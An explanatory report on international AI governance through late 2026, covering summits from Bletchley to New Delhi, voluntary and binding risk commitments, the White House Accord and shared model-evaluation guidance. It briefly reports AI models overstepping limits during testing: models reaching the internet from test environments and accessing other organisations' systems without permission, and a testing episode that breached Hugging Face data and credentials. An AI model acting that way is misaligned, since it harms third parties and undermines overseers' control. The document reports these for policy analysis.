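# International Talks on AI Risk Management, Model Evaluation and Secure AI Supply Chains

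## What the talks cover and who takes part

International talks on artificial intelligence (AI) are the summits, standing bodies and bilateral negotiations in which governments, often joined by AI companies, try to agree on how to handle the most capable AI systems. They cover managing the risks of AI, evaluating AI models and securing the supply chain AI depends on. The series of world summits began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. By December 2026, governments were holding talks through the United Nations, the G7 group of rich democracies, a network of government testing institutes, a US-led supply-chain group and a new Chinese-led organisation, and the United States and China were also talking directly.

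### The three subjects

AI risk management means identifying what harm an AI system could do, deciding how much risk is acceptable, reducing it, and checking that the measures work. Sixteen AI companies promised to do this in May 2024, according to a UK government press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). The promise covers frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. For example, if the harm is help with making a dangerous pathogen, the company decides beforehand how much help would be intolerable, tests its model against that limit, adds safeguards if the model exceeds it, and tests again. If no safeguard works, the company has promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". The companies set these limits themselves, though they agreed to take advice from their home governments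 "as appropriate".

A line of that sort is only useful if someone can measure which side of it a model is on. Model evaluation, a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves under stated conditions, provides that measurement. A tester might give a model a practice computer network with known weaknesses, a fixed set of tools and a time limit, and record how often the model breaks in. The conditions matter because the same model may do much better with other tools or another hour. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation is the government body for such tests. It agreed in May 2026 to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, and had made similar agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, as Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, a Brookings Institution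 briefing and meeting summary.

The AI supply chain is everything needed to build and run AI. The physical part consists of minerals, energy, chips, data centres and networks. When a crate of AI chips passes through a port, for example, a government can ask where it came from, who bought it and whether it arrived. The digital part consists of data, software and model weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights has the model for most purposes.

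The digital supply chain can fail in ways that customs checks on chips cannot prevent. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI researchers testing unreleased models breached internal datasets and credentials at Hugging Face, a company whose site developers use to download models and data. A participant in the meeting that Tanner and colleagues summarise cited the breach as a reason for alarm about how little outsiders can see of safety work inside the leading companies. The breach happened during a model evaluation, so the three subjects overlap more than their definitions suggest.

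### What each kind of outcome obliges anyone to do

These talks produce treaties, political declarations, voluntary company commitments or technical guidance. Treaties differ greatly in legal force from the other three, and news reports of an "agreement" often omit this difference.

A treaty binds the states that ratify it, while signing, which comes earlier, mainly signals an intention to ratify. The leading example in AI is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence of the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the European Union. The Council of Europe (2026) calls it the first legally binding international treaty in its field and counted 21 signatories on 15 June 2026. The European Union ratified it on 15 May 2026, according to a separate announcement (Council of Europe, 2026). Canada and Japan signed in February 2025, but the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council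 of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* shows no ratification by either. The convention takes effect three months or slightly more after five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, according to the encyclopedia entry *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. It has a chapter on managing risks and impacts, but its purpose is to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and it does not cover chips or minerals.

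A political declaration records a view that governments share, but it is not legally binding. The declaration from the New Delhi summit of February 2026 is an extreme case. Its endorsers mostly "take note of" or "recognize" projects that are themselves voluntary, and Daily Sabah, in *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026), found no concrete commitments in it. Declarations can still have some effect. Governments sometimes refuse to sign them, which suggests that the wording matters to them, and a declaration can start work that continues after the meeting. At Bletchley, the participants resolved to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety, and a year later ten governments and institutions had formed one.

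A company that breaks a voluntary commitment risks little beyond its reputation, unless a legislature has written the same duty into law. Companies that signed the 2024 commitments promised to publish their risk thresholds before the Paris summit of February 2025. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025), the American non-profit METR, which studies the dangerous capabilities of AI models, counted twenty signatories and twelve companies with a published safety policy. IBM, Samsung and the Chinese company Zhipu were among the original sixteen signatories but not among those twelve. The promise alone gave no government the power to make them publish. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the commitments but said on the day they were announced that they would "obviously" need regulation alongside them.

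Technical guidance covers testing methods, standards and reporting templates. It obliges nobody unless a law, a regulator or a contract refers to it, which happens more often than one might expect. A standard that a regulator relies on can quickly change what a company does, even when a declaration by ninety governments may not. European standards bodies have approved the first of a series of standards that support the EU's AI Act, and some participants in the Brookings meeting counted this among the real gains of summer 2026.

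### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The first summit, on 1 and 2 November 2023, was about the dangers of AI. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or not. They were particularly concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and said that developers of frontier AI have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing.

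China was absent from a smaller meeting on the second day. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records that ten countries and the European Union met with AI companies there to discuss how governments and developers could work together on testing models. The same eleven participants later backed the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). So China's position in the later talks, where it helps to describe the risks but does not join the group that tests for them, dates from the first summit.

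The Seoul summit followed on 21 and 22 May 2024, and safety was still its main subject. Ten countries and the European Union backed the leaders' declaration, and 27 countries and the European Union backed a ministerial statement the next day, according to *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The promises by sixteen companies came out of the same summit.

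Safety was no longer the main subject at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. The summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) lists access to AI as its first priority, followed by innovation, jobs and the environment. The fifth of its six sections praises the safety work of the Bletchley and Seoul summits. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *AI Action Summit*, reported that the discussion of AI risks had been a sideshow. China and more than fifty other countries signed the statement, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not.

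The New Delhi summit in February 2026 was the first in the series to be held in the Global South and by far the broadest. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 90 countries, including the United States, China and the United Kingdom, as endorsers of the declaration, along with the European Union and a UN agricultural fund. Early reports, such as Fortune (2026), gave a total of 88. According to *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026), the summit turned from theoretical hazards to spreading AI's benefits.

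 (*The Batch* is a newsletter for AI developers.) The turn had really come a year earlier, in Paris.

Word counts in the summit texts roughly support this. The word "risk" occurs more than fifteen times in the Bletchley Declaration, once in the Paris statement and nowhere in the New Delhi declaration. These counts probably overstate the change, because work on testing had by then moved to a separate body and no longer needed a summit. But most of the governments that joined later also have no frontier AI company to worry about and would like more access to the technology. Tanner and colleagues note that in the more than 1,500 written submissions the UN gathered for its own talks in 2026, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first.

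It is unclear why the United States refused the Paris text but accepted the one from New Delhi. Neither text is legally binding, so legal force cannot explain the difference, but their content may. In Paris, the participants reaffirmed their commitment to a UN dialogue on AI governance, whereas the New Delhi declaration stresses growth and respect for national sovereignty. The American delegation in New Delhi still warned against centralised global control, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit*.

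### The main arrangements

Between summits, governments work through several other arrangements. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network) had "AI Safety Institutes" in its name until December 2025. Its ten members share methods for testing models, and the United Kingdom coordinates their work, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*. At the UN, a Scientific Panel of 40 experts assesses the evidence on AI, and a Global Dialogue brings all 193 member states together to discuss policy. Pax Silica is the American-led group for the physical supply chain. China's similarly ambitious group, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), covers a different subject, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in July 2026. The G7's Hiroshima AI Process asks companies to report on how they manage risk.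 The newest arrangement is an incident channel, which the United States and China use to communicate about events in which an AI system causes harm or comes close to it.

| Arrangement | Start | Subject | Type of outcome | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits | 2023 | Risk management at first, later access and adoption | Political declarations | Joined at Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi | Joined at Bletchley, Seoul and New Delhi; refused in Paris |
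| Hiroshima AI Process (G7) | 2023 | Risk management | Voluntary code and reporting framework for companies | No | Yes |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 2024 | Risk management | Voluntary company commitment | One of the first 16 companies | Nine of the first 16 companies |
| The Network | 2024 | Model evaluation | Technical guidance | No | Yes |
| UN Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue | 2025; first report and session in 2026 | Evidence on AI; AI policy in general | Reports and discussion | Yes, as a UN member | Yes, at working level |
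| Pax Silica | 2025 | Physical supply chain | Political declarations | No | Leads |
| WAICO | Proposed 2025, agreement signed 2026 | AI development and cooperation | Founding agreement of an organisation | Leads | No |
| Incident channel | Agreed in September 2026 | AI incidents | Agreement between two governments | Yes | Yes |

The last two columns matter because the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15%, according to the Scientific Panel. An arrangement without the United States therefore leaves out most of this computing power, while one without China leaves out much less. But China's share understates its influence, because Chinese companies release many models that anyone can download. Participants in the Brookings meeting thought these releases had done more for other countries than Chinese diplomacy had.

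Participation can also mean little. The United States sent a senior adviser from the White House science office to the first Global Dialogue in Geneva, where she spoke about adoption and economic growth. WAICO attracted no Western members and few African ones, and participants in the Brookings meeting described it as more about optics than clear commitments. Several also asked what Pax Silica had to offer without a public roadmap. These remarks were anonymous and came from one mostly transatlantic discussion in July 2026, so they are better evidence of how participants felt about the initiatives than of what the initiatives achieved.

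Companies have taken on a larger role in the talks. France invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral AI and Salesforce to a working lunch with the G7 leaders at Évian in June 2026. The next month, the UN's telecommunications agency helped to launch a commission that includes both chief executives and heads of state. Governments can hardly negotiate about frontier AI without the companies that build it. But these companies would be subject to any resulting rules, and they hold much of the information that governments would need to write them.

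### "Super intelligence" in American documents

American documents from late 2026 may call AI "Super Intelligence", or SI. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order to replace the term "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Federal agencies are to use the new term in their letters, websites, reports and policy papers. The order keeps the existing legal definition of AI, which is a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that humans set, as Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. This definition is broad enough to include a spam filter. Existing legal definitions remain unchanged for now, according to Dickey in *AI by any other name?*.

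AI developers use "superintelligence", usually as one word, to mean a hypothetical intellect that exceeds human abilities. An American official who speaks of super intelligence in late 2026 may mean that, but more often means AI of any kind. The agencies do not yet use the new term consistently. Giella found that the State Department's page on Pax Silica calls the group its "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" but uses "AI" four times further down.

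## What governments and companies have promised about managing AI risk

The texts that governments and companies have signed since 2023 differ in length and legal force, but most describe parts of the same procedure. A developer identifies a risk, sets a threshold, tests the model against it, adds safeguards, decides whether to release the model, and reports what it did. Leaving out one step can make the others nearly useless. For instance, a company that tests thoroughly but never set a threshold can call any result acceptable.

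### The risk management cycle

Company safety frameworks mostly follow the same pattern. According to Oxford AIGI's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025), they define when a system reaches a high-risk capability, and reaching it triggers further assessment and mitigation. For example, the developer of a model that is good at finding software flaws first works out what harm it could do, perhaps by helping criminals to attack hospitals. The developer then writes down a threshold, such as "the model can break into a well-defended network without human help", and its testers try to make the model do this. If they succeed, the company adds safeguards. It might train the model to refuse such requests, watch for suspicious accounts and guard the weights against theft. Then it tests again, because the release decision should depend on the risk that remains after the safeguards, known as residual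 risk.

Setting the threshold is the hardest step. The example above is a capability threshold, based on what the model can do. A risk threshold is based on how much harm to expect, so setting one requires more information. Suppose that 100 people a year attempt a certain attack, that each has a 0.01% chance of success without the model, and that the model raises this to 0.03%. The model then adds 100 × 0.0002 = 0.02 successful attacks a year, or one every fifty years. These numbers are invented, and the calculation is difficult in practice because nobody has good figures for the number of attackers or for how much a model helps them. A company that uses a capability threshold avoids the calculation but does not state how much danger it has accepted.

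Experts discussed this problem around the time of the Paris summit. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* records that participants thought the thresholds of older industries would be hard to copy because frontier systems are new, with few past incidents to learn from, and general-purpose, which makes their possible harms hard to list. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it. That seems to be a good reason to start with rough thresholds and revise them, but it doesn't address the difficulty of listing a general-purpose system's harms, since a nuclear plant has one main purpose.

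### The Seoul commitments

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024 remain the most complete voluntary text on this risk management cycle. Under the full wording, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), companies agree to assess risks before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They also agree to set thresholds for severe risks, give specific examples of what would be intolerable, and monitor how close a model is to crossing the thresholds. They agree to explain which safeguards they will use and what they will do if a model reaches a threshold, and they promise to withhold the model as a last resort.

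Several of these duties are weaker than they appear. Companies may base their thresholds on capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the setting in which people use the model, so two companies can both comply with thresholds that can't be compared. Each company judges the residual risk itself. Companies should consider the results of outside testers "as appropriate". They must also explain how outsiders take part in assessing their risks "if at all", so a company can meet this duty by stating that it involves no outsiders.

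The reporting duty has a similar gap, because each company decides what it can withhold from the public. Companies may withhold information that would increase risk, or commercially sensitive information if the harm of publishing it would outweigh the benefit to society. There are good reasons for such an exception, since a full account of how a model fails could help an attacker. Companies should still share more detail with trusted actors such as their home governments.

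Governments had meant to narrow these differences. At the end of the Seoul summit, 27 nations agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, including for AI help with biological and chemical weapons, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Neither the Paris statement nor the New Delhi declaration contains such thresholds. The UK government did add more companies to its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute nevertheless thought the Paris summit's emphasis on benefits put the future of the commitments in question.

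### The Hiroshima code and its reports

The G7's Hiroshima code of conduct, which dates from Japan's G7 presidency in 2023, is older, broader and less exact than the Seoul text. It lists 11 actions for organisations that develop advanced AI. These cover assessing and reducing risks before and after release, security, labelling AI-generated content and research on global problems. The code does not include a commitment to set a threshold in advance and stop if a model stays above it.

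Unlike the Seoul commitments, the code has a standard form on which companies report. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation of mostly rich countries, launched this reporting framework in February 2025. OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* describes structured questions, based on the 11 actions, about risk assessment, incident reporting, information sharing and other topics. A company might have to explain how it identifies risks or whom it tells when something goes wrong. The framework makes it possible to compare companies' answers.

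Only organisations in eligible jurisdictions can take part. OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* requires them to complete the form at least once a year and attest that their answers are accurate to the best of their knowledge. The OECD may ask for additional submissions between reports. CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* reports that the companies that pledged to join the first cycle included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Japanese firms such as Fujitsu and NEC.

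The OECD publishes each company's answers online, in full and under the company's name, and states that it does not "review, screen, verify, or redact" them. Its analysts later use the answers to write overviews of how companies manage risk, and the next overview will include those that arrived by 1 September 2026. Unverified answers are still useful because they put companies' statements on record, and a journalist or former employee can contradict a false one.

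A company that does not report faces no penalty. It is left off the web page that lists participants, but it gives up little, since the OECD does not treat a listing as an endorsement or certification. These weak incentives may explain why participation has grown slowly. The first batch contained 19 reports, according to OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency*, and 25 organisations had published one by 4 May 2026, according to CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*. On 28 May the OECD (2026) launched a second version of the framework, designed to attract more small and medium-sized firms. This should increase the number of reports, but it will do less for the management of severe risks, which come mainly from a handful of large developers that could already take part.

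### What New Delhi and Évian added

The New Delhi declaration of February 2026 leaves nearly the whole risk management cycle to companies. It stresses "industry-led voluntary measures" and technical solutions. MeriTalk noted that this fits the position of the Trump administration, whose science adviser, Michael Kratsios, prefers separate rules for each sector.

Companies made two separate promises at the summit, known as the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* reports that both are voluntary. One is to share aggregated data on how people use AI, so that governments can study its effects on jobs and skills. The other is to evaluate models in more languages and for more local uses. Better tests in Hindi or Swahili could reveal failures that English tests miss, including safeguards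 that do not work in those languages. Fortune's *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) called the promises "safety commitments", which overstates them, because they set no threshold and do not oblige a company to act on a bad result.

At their June 2026 meeting in Évian, the G7 leaders responded to the rapid progress of frontier AI with a request to finance ministers and central bank governors (*Leaders statement for a more balanced durable resilient growth*, 2026). These officials are to work with regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how frontier models could affect financial stability, productivity and labour markets, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). The assessment belongs to the first step of the cycle, identifying risks, and covers mainly economic ones. It could matter in practice because financial supervisors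 already have legal powers over banks. If they concluded that a model could break into payment systems, they could order banks to prepare, whatever the model's developer had promised.

The leaders also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to give other countries access to advanced American models from companies such as Anthropic. Any such scheme would need someone to decide which models are too dangerous for general release and who may still have access to them. So far, companies have mostly made these decisions alone.

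The G7 Research Group (2026), which tracks whether G7 members keep their promises, found that digital commitments accounted for a smaller share of the total at the Évian summit than the 47% of the year before, but judged that their substance more than compensated for this. On managing frontier risks, however, the summit's commitments consisted of a request for analysis.

### The binding rules in Europe

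The Council of Europe's AI convention places its duties on states, so it affects companies only through the laws a state uses to carry it out. Its chapter on risk requires states to adopt measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce the risks of AI, and to consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban. States must also address risks from private actors, but each can choose how. The European Union attached a declaration on this point to its ratification, according to the Dutch Treaty Database.

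The Council of Europe's AI convention, which opened for signature in September 2024, was also not yet in force in the summer of 2026. The Dutch Treaty Database listed no date for its entry into force at that time, even for the European Union. The Union is not a member of the Council of Europe, so its ratification does not count towards the three required from member states.

The EU's AI Act applies directly to developers. Its duties for providers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025. The strictest duties cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes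 of any model whose training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Training compute is easy to measure but is a weak indicator of what a particular model can do.

The code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how a company can meet these duties. Under its safety and security chapter, a signatory identifies systemic risks, writes down in advance what level of risk is acceptable, tests the model, adds safeguards, and goes ahead only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. It also sends a report on the model to the Commission's AI Office before release. Much of this resembles the Seoul text, but here the AI Office can question companies and fine them.

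Signing the code is voluntary, but companies must obey the Act whether or not they sign. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so both must show by other means that they comply with the Act. Each company still proposes its own acceptable level of risk, so even the most binding of these texts has not produced the shared thresholds that 27 nations promised in Seoul.

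### The White House Accord

In the United States, by contrast, President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns xAI) signed a two-page national text, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September 2026. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, reported that Meta's chief executive had drafted the accord, and that Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign.

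*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the Accord's four layers of control. Each company needs internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including for cyber, biological and chemical risks. An internal team checks that these controls work, as does an independent external auditor or evaluator. A committee of independent board members receives the reports and makes sure that problems are fixed.

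The Accord's main addition to the Seoul commitments is the outside auditor. All six companies or their AI subsidiaries had already signed the Seoul commitments, which left outside assessment largely to their discretion. In other respects, the Accord promises less than the Seoul text. It contains no thresholds and no promise to withhold a dangerous model, and the reports go to the company's own board and need not be published.

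The commitments had no deadlines until 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company is to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027. The White House, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, says the companies "will aim" to have their board committees review compliance by the same day. The companies are therefore due to hire auditors a month before the deadline for the standards to audit against, and no date is set for the auditors to finish.

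The order of these deadlines is not necessarily a mistake, since an auditor who starts early can help make the standards testable. But an auditor who helps write the standards for a paying client is less independent when judging the result. How well this arrangement works will depend largely on which auditors the companies hire.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) noted that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised them before. The administration has a task force to follow up, chaired by the director of national intelligence. It adopted its charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). The task force can call meetings and announce dates, but the Accord gives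 it no power to punish a company that misses a date.

In the United States, an executive order of 2 June 2026 led to a separate, voluntary framework under which the government reviews frontier models. The administration kept the framework confidential, and in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups asked the president to publish it. It is harder to justify keeping the rules of the review secret than keeping a model's weaknesses secret.

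The table compares how far each text covers the cycle.

| Text | Identify risks | Set a threshold | Test | Add safeguards | Decide on release | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Yes | Each company sets its own | Yes; outside testers optional | Yes | No release if the risk stays above the threshold | To the public, with exceptions |
| Hiroshima code and OECD framework | Yes | Not required | Yes | Yes | No fixed rule | To the public, unverified |
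| New Delhi texts | Effects on jobs and skills | No | More languages and uses | Left to industry | No | Aggregated data on use |
| Évian statement | Mainly economic risks | No | No | No | Access scheme discussed | No |
| Council of Europe convention | Yes | Left to states | Where appropriate | Yes | States consider bans on some uses | By states to one another |
| EU code of practice | Yes | Each company sets its own | Yes | Yes | Release only if the company judges the risk acceptable | To the AI Office |
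| White House Accord | Yes | No | Monitoring and an outside audit | Yes | No | To the company's board |

### Whether companies have kept their promises

At Bletchley in November 2023, four leading developers agreed to give government testers access to their models before release. Three of them had not done so by late April 2024, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Access has improved since then, and American government testers now have agreements with at least five developers.

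The promise to publish a safety framework is the easiest to check. By METR's count, at least eight of the twenty signatories had not published one by December 2025, ten months after the deadline. Most of these companies do not make the most capable models, so the gap matters less than it might appear.

A published framework may still be a poor one. In late 2025, researchers graded the frameworks of twelve developers against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries, and supported their grades with quotations from the frameworks. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse and treat risks, and how they organise responsibility for them. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A framework that combined the best practice on each criterion from all twelve would have scored 52%. Hardly any company had stated in numbers how much risk it would tolerate, or specified which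 capability would make it pause development.

The absolute scores are open to the objection that it is unfair to hold a young industry to the standards of aviation or nuclear power. The objection does not apply to the 52%, which counts only things that at least one AI company already does. The more serious limitation is that the researchers graded documents, and a company may be more or less careful in practice than its framework suggests.

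The OECD reports cannot close this gap. Perset and Fialho Esposito examined how 20 organisations identify and manage risks, but they relied on what the organisations wrote about themselves. The organisations also volunteered to take part, which companies with something to hide are unlikely to do.

Most evidence about companies' conduct comes from incidents. Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without permission, according to Mascellino. OpenAI and Meta also disclosed incidents during testing. All three companies had published frameworks. The incidents do not prove that the companies broke the Seoul commitments, which do not promise that there will be no incidents, but they do suggest that the companies paid too little attention in their frameworks to harm during testing, before any release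 decision. The Accord's clause on models that access systems in unintended ways looks like a response to these cases.

A company can, however, hold back a model when no law requires it to. Rugaber and colleagues report that, the day before the Accord, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, and its chief executive said that the company sometimes decides not to train a model. Outsiders cannot tell how often companies face such a choice and go ahead.

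### The case for voluntary promises

Speed is the best argument for the voluntary texts. The Seoul commitments came six months after Bletchley, and the first deadlines under the White House Accord fall three months after its signing. By contrast, the Council of Europe's convention was open for signature for twenty months before the European Union ratified it. Voluntary texts are also easier to revise as the science changes, and the Seoul commitments explicitly allow companies to change their approach if they publicly explain why.

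Voluntary texts can also cover companies that no single legislature governs. The Seoul signatories came from North America, Europe, the Middle East, South Korea and China, and it is hard to imagine that all their governments would have ratified a treaty on frontier AI by now. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought the Accord had another advantage because it balanced regulation with room to innovate, including in safety.

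One objection to these promises is that nobody enforces them. Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told Rugaber and colleagues that reducing the risks would take legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers. The race is the most important of these. Most leading companies have published a framework because doing so costs little, but withholding a finished model while a rival sells a similar one could cost billions. The promise is therefore weakest when it is most needed. Companies can also revise their frameworks, so a company under pressure can raise its threshold, explain why and still comply.

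Many Americans seem to share the doubt. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in September 2026, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The poll measures public trust in the companies, not whether they deserve it, but self-policing depends on trust more than regulation does.

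The evidence so far suggests that voluntary promises get companies to write down what they will do, but do little to show whether they do it. The promises are therefore most useful as drafts for law. The EU's code turned much of the Seoul procedure into something a regulator can examine, and the White House Accord acknowledges that "it may make sense to codify these steps". To do that, legislators would need to know what the auditors had found, but the Accord does not require the companies to tell them.

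## How governments agreed that models should be tested

The auditors that companies hire under the White House Accord will need a way to test models, and so will any government that wants to check a company's safety claims. Nine countries and the European Union have worked together in the Network on common methods since November 2024. They now agree on a good deal about how to run a test, but on much less about how to interpret the results.

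### The Network and its new name

The members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The American member is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

At first the members planned to work on risk as well as testing. In November 2024 the European Commission announced that the members would present a prototype of a joint test at their first meeting, so that their tests would eventually complement one another. They would also endorse a joint statement on how to assess the risks of advanced AI.

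The group was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025. Its members changed the name and made the United Kingdom coordinator that month at a meeting in San Diego, held alongside NeurIPS, a large AI research conference. The British government's press release, DSIT's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, attributed the name change to the group's evolving priorities and the pace of AI development. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, spoke of building the trust people need before they adopt the technology. The American explanation was more political and, like the British one, did not mention catastrophic risk. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says CAISI takes part to promote innovation, reflect American values and counter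 authoritarian influence.

CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* described the renaming as a change of mandate as well as name, which seems right. The Network is now named for a method rather than a purpose, and its members can use that method for different purposes. A government that worries about biological weapons and one that wants to buy a reliable chatbot both need sound measurements. The British and American institutes had dropped "safety" from their names earlier in 2025, so the Network probably followed its two most influential members. The Canadian, Australian and Singaporean institutes kept the word.

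### The eight points of consensus

In February 2026 the members published eight points they had agreed on in San Diego. The table is based on *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). In the table, "capability elicitation" means adjusting prompts, tools and settings so that a test shows the best a model can do.

| Point of consensus | What an evaluator has to do |
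|---|---|
| Clear objectives | Write down what the test is for before building or running it, and say so in the report |
| Transparency and reproducibility | Explain methods and choices in enough detail for others to repeat the test |
| Settings that suit the type of test | Decide whether to measure the model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use, and adjust prompts and settings to match |
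| Quality assurance | Look for errors, for example by reading transcripts, even on a small budget |
| Separate reporting | Describe each test on its own, including the elicitation behind it |
| Understandable headline findings | Write the main results for policymakers, and keep the technical detail as well |
| Validity | Report uncertainty, and test under conditions that resemble real use |
| Languages and cultures | Consider testing in several languages and settings, because safeguards may work differently in each |

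Most of this would be obvious to a statistician. AI companies would still have to change their practice to follow it, because they publish different sets of tests in incompatible formats and often omit the settings readers need to interpret a score.

The choice between measuring best and ordinary performance can change a score more than any of the other choices. Someone assessing misuse should usually measure a model's best performance, since a determined criminal will try several prompts. A hospital buying a chatbot cares more about how it ordinarily performs for a busy nurse.

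The points are not binding, and NIST called the consensus "preliminary". The American government has since been less open about its own testing. In August, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the White House had finished its confidential framework for reviewing frontier models but had not disclosed the metrics or when companies would start using it.

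### NIST's draft and the Network's guidance

Two weeks before the Network published its points, CAISI released a much more detailed draft, NIST AI 800-2. It covers automated benchmark evaluations, in which a model works through a fixed set of questions or tasks and software marks the answers. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes three parts: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. CAISI wrote the voluntary practices mainly for technical staff at organisations that build, use or test AI systems, and took comments on the draft until 31 March 2026.

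The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science finished its own guidance, *Best Practice* (2026), when members met in Seoul in July 2026. *Best Practice* builds on the American draft. It adopts three of the draft's design principles: comparability between tests, resemblance to real use, and control of costs. It also refers readers to NIST for detail at almost every step. But it is written for a narrower audience of third-party evaluators, organisations that test models they did not build. It covers elicitation in more detail, drawing on British methods, and leaves out the interpretation of results.

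The American draft therefore strongly influenced what ten members now recommend, partly because NIST had a full text ready when the others were still listing principles. As a result, an evaluator who follows the Network's guidance will have little trouble following NIST's. Having fewer conflicting standards helps small organisations that test for clients in several countries.

### Choosing what to measure

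An evaluator starts by stating why the test is necessary and exactly what it should measure. "Can this model answer graduate-level chemistry questions without help?" is specific enough to test, while "Is this model good at chemistry?" is too vague. The specific question also limits what anyone may conclude, since a high score would not show that the model can guide a beginner through a laboratory procedure.

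The evaluator then surveys existing benchmarks, reads some of the questions and records what each benchmark can measure. A benchmark is saturated if the best models all score so highly that their scores no longer distinguish them. It is contaminated if its questions are in a model's training data, because a high score may then come from memorization. Evaluators also need a baseline for comparison, because 10% could be excellent on a test where human experts score 5%.

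Software marks some kinds of answer more easily than others, so automation may lead evaluators to measure whatever is easy to mark. The Network advises them to consider separately whether to automate marking, and to compare the software's marks with human marks on a sample. The comparison matters most when a language model does the marking, because it may give the same answer different marks on different days.

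### Eliciting and recording what a model can do

A model may fail a task because it lacks the ability or because the evaluator phrased the prompt badly, so evaluators try several prompts and settings. But they may then keep whichever prompt happens to work on the test questions and report a score that the model would not reach on new ones. The Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

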